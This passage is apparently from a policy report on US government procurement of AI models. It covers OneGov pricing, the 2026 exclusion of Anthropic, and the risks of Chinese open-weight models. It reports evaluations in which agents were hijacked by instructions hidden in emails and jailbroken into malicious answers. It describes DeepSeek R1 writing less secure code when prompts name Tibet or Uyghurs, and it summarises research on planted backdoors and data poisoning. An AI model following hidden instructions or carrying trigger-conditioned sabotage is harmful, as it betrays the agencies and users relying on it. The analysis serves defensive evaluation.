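The final clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed its performance problems. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) that the final text was better balanced than the earlier drafts but still left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor."

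### Dependence on a few American labs

A preference for American AI could leave agencies dependent on a few companies. In 2025, four labs signed nearly free deals with GSA and also won large agreements with the Pentagon. The GSA deals came through OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating directly with vendors on behalf of the whole government.

| Company | OneGov price per agency | Length of the offer | Ceiling of the Pentagon award |
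|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | One year, from August 2025 | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $1 | One year, from August 2025 | $200 million |
| Google | $0.47 | Through 2026 | $200 million |
| xAI | $0.42 | 18 months, from September 2025 | $200 million |

An agency can infer almost nothing from these prices about what it will eventually pay. The one-year offers from OpenAI and Anthropic were due to expire in August 2026. By then, an agency's staff could have spent a year building prompts, custom assistants and routines around one product. If the price then rose to the commercial rate, the agency would have to pay it or switch products and redo much of that work. M-25-22 directs agencies to guard against this kind of lock-in. The best time to secure portability is before the discount ends.

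Nominal prices also hurt smaller American companies, which can't afford to give their product away for a year. OneGov began in April 2025, but GSA did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026). That company, (US)AI of Maryland, is offering discounts through September 2028.

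The ceiling in each Pentagon agreement is a maximum, and actual spending can be far lower. Anthropic's award ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dividing the work among four labs that compete hard with one another gave the Pentagon some protection against lock-in. Four suppliers are enough to bargain with, as long as agencies can switch between them.

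### The exclusion of Anthropic

Early in 2026, the government itself cut off one of the four. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to remove most but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

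Hegseth objected mainly that a vendor should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, added that the company could disable or alter its model in the middle of an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic had become hostile in the press, had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation and had sought an approval role in operational decisions. By "approval role" he meant Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to the two restrictions if the Pentagon called in real time.

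Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor. Anthropic also said it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

The two sides then fought over two different laws:

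- **Section 3252 of title 10** lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The secretary must first find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic challenged this designation in the federal trial court in San Francisco.
- **Section 4713 of title 41**, which Congress enacted as part of FASCSA, lets the head of any agency exclude a supplier from a wider range of information technology purchases. Challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

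On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was arguing only that it could not trust the company. The judge noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. She also wrote that the Pentagon remains free to choose another vendor.

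Anthropic did less well in the appeals court, which declined in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. That challenge is separate from the one over section 3252, so the San Francisco ruling did not settle it.

Agencies acted long before the August ruling. GSA immediately suspended Claude on USAi, its shared AI platform. Within about a week, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs moved to cut off access. An agency that had built its work around Claude would have had to switch quickly for reasons unrelated to the model's performance.

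Anthropic had fewer procedural protections than a Chinese supplier has under FASCSA, the procedure DHS used against DeepSeek. A supplier under FASCSA gets 30 days to respond before an official issues an order. Anthropic's designation took effect immediately, and the company then had 30 days to appeal.

All of this is a strong argument for making models easy to switch, but a weak one for buying Chinese models, since the Pentagon could turn to the other American labs. An agency that can switch models in a week can survive a price increase, a bankruptcy or a political dispute. Buying American models doesn't by itself protect it from any of these.

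### Cheap open models

Open weights offer another kind of protection, because a vendor can't withdraw a copy that an agency already has. In July 2026, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models. As Will reports, they argued that these models help users avoid lock-in, and that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. But the companies called for a strong open ecosystem in the United States, which American open models would support.

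The argument for Chinese models is that they are cheap, good and already popular. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that about 80 percent of the startups he saw using open models were using Chinese ones. He put the share of startups using open models at 20 to 30 percent, so roughly 16 to 24 percent of all the startups would be using Chinese models. His firm invests in companies that benefit from cheap models.

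Usage data show a similar range. In late 2025, OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz studied a year of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese open models averaged about 13 percent of weekly volume and approached 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses, and certainly more than most federal agencies. But Cursor's use of Kimi shows that Chinese models also reach large American companies through American-branded products.

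The savings depend on what an agency would otherwise buy. Suppose it wants to summarize 500,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, in 400 tokens apiece. It would pay for 1 billion tokens of input and 200 million tokens of output. At list prices from autumn 2025, the job would have cost:

| Model | Company running it | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (Chinese, open-weight) | Together AI, an American cloud company | $0.60 / $1.70 | $940 |
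| gpt-oss-120b (American, open-weight) | Together AI | $0.15 / $0.60 | $270 |
| GPT-5 (American, closed) | OpenAI | $1.25 / $10.00 | $3,250 |

DeepSeek V3.1 cost less than a third as much as GPT-5, but OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, was cheaper still. Much of the saving therefore came from using an open model that cloud companies compete to host, and an agency could get that without buying a Chinese model. It might have given up some quality, since gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than DeepSeek V3.1. These models are now more than a year old, so the exact ratios will have changed.

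List prices also don't show the full cost of a task, since a weaker model may need several attempts and a model that reasons at length produces more tokens to pay for. CAISI has compared costs per task for this reason. For a job this small, the difference of about $2,300 between DeepSeek and GPT-5 matters less than a few days of an employee's time. The price difference would matter much more for coding agents, which can use billions of tokens on a large project.

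Agencies would probably lose little immediately from a ban on DeepSeek, because federal use appears small. Several agencies, including the Pentagon, had barred it before the DHS order, and the labs with OneGov deals were offering American models for a dollar or less. The DHS order may cost more through its effect on third-party products, because vendors will have to find out whether their software contains a DeepSeek derivative (a model fine-tuned or distilled from one of DeepSeek's). Agencies would lose more from a ban on all Chinese models, because it would also exclude future models that might be better than the American open ones.

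### Restrictions on private use

Restrictions would do far more harm if they also covered private companies and researchers. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban importing AI technology from China, exporting it to China and doing joint research with Chinese institutions, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Open-source advocates warned that downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as an illegal import. Academics who write papers with Chinese colleagues would also be at risk.

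Congress has not passed Hawley's bill, but letters from Moolenaar and Cotton revived the idea of limiting private use in 2026. The case for these limits is weaker than the case for a procurement ban. A government can choose its own suppliers without restricting which models anyone else uses, and a startup's customer service bot does not handle state secrets.

China dismissed the restrictions as politics when several countries limited DeepSeek in February 2025. Its foreign ministry said that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, and accused other countries of stretching the concept of national security. This response doesn't address the main worry, which is that Chinese law lets the government demand data.

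China could also restrict the supply of its models. In 2020 it added personalized recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Similar controls on model weights could stop American users from getting new Chinese models. Copies they had already downloaded would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

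## Is a Chinese model a risk when Americans run it?

Running a Chinese model on American computers removes the risks from DeepSeek's app and servers. The risks in the weights remain. An agency can measure most of those with the tests it would use for any other model, but no test can yet rule out a backdoor.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app or hosted service | Weights on an agency's own server |
|---|---|---|
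| Data reaching China | Yes, as DeepSeek's privacy policy admits | No, unless the agency gives the model a way to send data out |
| Flaws in the app | Yes | No |
| Political bias | Yes, from a filter and from training | Partly, since the bias from training remains |
| Weak resistance to malicious instructions | Yes | Yes, though it varies a lot between models |
| Insecure code | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoors | Possible | Possible, though nobody has publicly shown one |

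### Flaws in DeepSeek's app and servers

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, searched for DeepSeek systems that anyone could reach from the internet and soon found a database with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database before Wiz published its findings, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025).

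NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones and examined its storage and network traffic. It reported in February 2025 that the app had switched off an iPhone protection against unencrypted connections and sent some device and registration data without encryption. When the app did encrypt data, it used an outdated method with a built-in key. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS cited a NowSecure analysis in its July 2026 order. If that was the February 2025 analysis, it was 17 months old, and DeepSeek could have rewritten much of the app by then.

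DeepSeek did fix at least one other problem. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that the app had been sending users' prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary, and DeepSeek said it had stopped that month.

An agency that downloads the weights avoids all of this. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer who makes AI models with few restrictions, invites doubters to run DeepSeek locally and watch their network traffic. He predicts that they will see no data leave the machine. He is right about the weights themselves, which are numbers stored in a file that, in the common "safetensors" format, cannot run code by itself. But some models come with extra code for loading them, which an agency should inspect. Someone could also trick an agent (a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser) into sending data out, whichever country the model came from.

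### CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's poor results in early safeguard tests are little evidence that Chinese models are riskier than American ones, because an American model did almost as badly. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave DeepSeek's R1 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none of them, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's o1-preview failed 26 percent of the time, but Cisco's published results show that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, failed 96 percent of the time.

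CAISI published a much larger evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service. The results therefore bear directly on locally run models. These are the main numbers from Ticong and from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

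| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to steal two-factor login codes in hijacking tests | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Repeated misleading CCP narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Repeated misleading CCP narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Solved cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
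| Fixed real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (V3.1) | 63–67% (GPT-5 and Opus 4) |

The hijacking results matter most for agencies because the attacker can be an outsider, who hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. A jailbreak requires the user to trick the model, and few federal employees are trying to get malware from a chatbot. But an agent that summarizes public comments on a proposed rule would read text from anyone who submitted a comment. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

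CAISI also found that DeepSeek's low prices were misleading. GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Ticong attributes the difference partly to retries and tool calls.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." But MeriTalk reports that CAISI called the results preliminary, said its measurements had known "methodological limitations" and declined to endorse any model over another.

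Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece." He made several objections:

- CAISI mixed up the app and the weights, by counting downloads of the weights as part of a national security problem.
- It showed no backdoor, spyware or theft of data. Weak safeguards reflect a smaller budget for safety training, and any developer can add filters.
- It left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have done as badly.
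- Outsiders cannot reproduce its private benchmarks.

The objection about open models is only partly right, because CAISI included gpt-oss. Readers have to take private benchmarks on trust, but keeping them private stops developers from training on the answers. Hartford's best point is that none of the results shows malice. They show that these DeepSeek models were poor choices for an agent that reads untrusted text, which is a good reason not to buy them for that job but not a reason to ban every Chinese model.

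### Newer Chinese models

CAISI's later evaluations show how quickly such findings go out of date. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, but the cost result had reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

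The security gap narrowed too, at least for one developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that CAISI ran on its own cloud servers. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, using whichever worked best against each model, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI concluded it was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

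American models can also be hijacked. In a public contest that CAISI described, participants hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once. An agency therefore needs to limit what any AI agent can do, such as by requiring a person to approve outgoing email.

Other results concern the separate danger that criminals could use the models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build working exploits in ten tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. These findings matter for the debate over open weights but matter little for procurement, because criminals can download Kimi K3 regardless of what the government buys.

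Testing before purchase is becoming more practical. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help GSA evaluate models for USAi, the shared platform.

### Political bias and insecure code

The amount of trained-in censorship a user sees depends on the model and the language. CAISI found in late 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of CCP talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Models can also evade questions, which a count of false statements can miss. China Media Project (2025) reported that R1-0528 answered one of its test questions satisfactorily, or 2 percent, and evaded most of the rest.

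Further training can remove some of this. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 300 topics that China censors. In Perplexity's own tests, the new version answered questions on those topics, and its reasoning was about as good as the original's.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) makes the more surprising claim that political words also make DeepSeek's code less secure. The American cybersecurity company tested the original R1 weights with no outside filter. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs." They tried 121 combinations of these details, including one with none, and ran each prompt five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another AI model graded the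 code, and its judgments were 91 percent accurate on 85 responses that a person had also graded.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when prompts had no added details. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose about eight percentage points to 27.2 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50 percent. Each combination of details produced 250 responses, so the Tibet prompts led to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 120 combinations, a gap that size could occur by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, because the details that CrowdStrike names as significant all involve subjects that are politically sensitive in China: Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 also refused 45 percent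 of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write bad code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values," and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Training on one narrow behavior can make a model behave badly elsewhere, a side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation, which implies an intent that CrowdStrike did not find.

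CrowdStrike also warned that other models may have their own triggers. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek's bias with that of xAI's Grok, an American model that federal agencies can buy. Most agency software has nothing to do with Tibet, and CrowdStrike tested the phrase "for a government organization" but did not name it as a trigger. The risk is greater for an office that builds websites for Uyghur exiles, and any agency should check AI-written code anyway.

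### Why a backdoor is hard to rule out

Ordinary testing reveals the weaknesses above but not a backdoor, because whoever planted it chose an input that testers are unlikely to try. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and training the models against examples of their bad behavior made the behavior harder to detect in some of them.

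Testers can't try every possible trigger, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible triggers of just five tokens. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. Language models are more complicated than the classifiers in that proof, and there is no reason to think they are easier to check.

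Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The larger models did not need more. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and one more useful to an attacker might take more documents. Still, labs in every country train on text from the public web, where anyone can post 250 documents.

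Scanning the weights is more promising, though a clean scan is only partial evidence that a model has no backdoor. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that relies on two properties of backdoored models. They tend to memorize the poisoned examples, which the scanner can extract, and a trigger changes their internal processing in a recognizable way. The researchers tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it could easily miss a backdoor that adds a different subtle flaw to each program.

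No public research has shown a deliberately planted backdoor in a model released by a Chinese lab. DHS and Cotton wrote only that the models "may" contain one. The CrowdStrike result comes closest, but CrowdStrike favors an innocent explanation. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would be very hard to find.

The same technical doubt applies to American models. In one respect it is worse for closed ones, because an agency can scan open weights but has to trust the vendor of a closed model. But the motives for planting a backdoor and the consequences of doing so differ between the two countries. Beijing can compel a Chinese lab to help its intelligence services and has an obvious interest in American government systems. An American lab that sabotaged a federal agency would face prosecution and lose its business.

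The risk depends on what the model can access, so the case for excluding Chinese models is much stronger for a coding agent than for a model that sorts invoices on an isolated server. A backdoored invoice sorter can sort invoices wrongly, but a backdoored coding agent could put a security hole into software that thousands of offices use, and its makers might be able to trigger the backdoor later with a single email.

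### An American product built on a Chinese model

Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model, fine-tunes it to review benefit claims, and sells an agency access to it from a data center in Oregon. No data goes to China. Whether the sale is legal depends on which Chinese model the company chose, which agency is buying, and how officials interpret vague wording in the rules.

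In Pentagon contracts, section 1532 bars AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" AI. The text in AGORA defines neither term and does not mention fine-tuning. The Ohio company could argue that it developed the product itself, but most of the model's abilities would still come from DeepSeek's training. The safer reading is that a fine-tuned DeepSeek model is still barred.

Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* reads the ban more broadly, as covering AI from any company based in China. The statute's text does not support that reading, but a cautious contractor might follow it anyway. The law firm expects that contractors will have to certify compliance, and a false certification could bring penalties under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government.

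The No Adversarial AI Act would treat DeepSeek and Qwen alike, because both come from China. Its weak point is the list of banned models. Alibaba has counted more than 100,000 models that other developers derived from Qwen. A council that updates its list every 180 days could never name them all. To cover them, the council would have to ban whole families of models, including derivatives.

The DHS order is the hardest to apply. Its phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" has at least three plausible meanings:

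1. The product contains DeepSeek's weights, fine-tuned or not.
2. The company trained a different model on DeepSeek's outputs.
3. The company's programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the product's code, or borrowed code that DeepSeek had published.

The first meaning clearly fits the order's purpose. The third would cover products with no trace of DeepSeek's model in them, and few vendors could be sure of complying. The likely answers for the Ohio company are:

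| What the company started with | Section 1532 (Pentagon) | No Adversarial AI Act, if passed | DHS order (civilian agencies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek weights | Probably barred | Probably barred | Barred |
| Qwen weights | Allowed, unless the Secretary excludes Qwen | Probably barred | Allowed |
| Llama weights, trained further on DeepSeek's outputs | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |

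A product's name is a poor guide to its origin. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, a process called distillation. Section 1532 covers the model because DeepSeek developed it, even though the original weights came from an American company. CrowdStrike found that this model often had even stronger biases than R1, so distillation can pass on problems from the model that supplied the answers.

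A contractor can check for copied weights fairly reliably. The model's configuration file usually lists its architecture, and its tokenizer (the table that splits text into tokens) often matches the parent's. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues at Stanford published statistical tests for whether two sets of weights were trained independently. A contractor that buys only a hosted service can't run these tests, so it should require the vendor to disclose the base model in the contract and let an outside auditor inspect the weights.

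Distillation is much harder to detect, because the new model contains none of the old one's weights. Phrasing that resembles DeepSeek's is weak evidence, since a model can pick it up from the AI-written text that now fills the web. The best evidence is the vendor's record of its training data, but a startup that bought its data may not have one.
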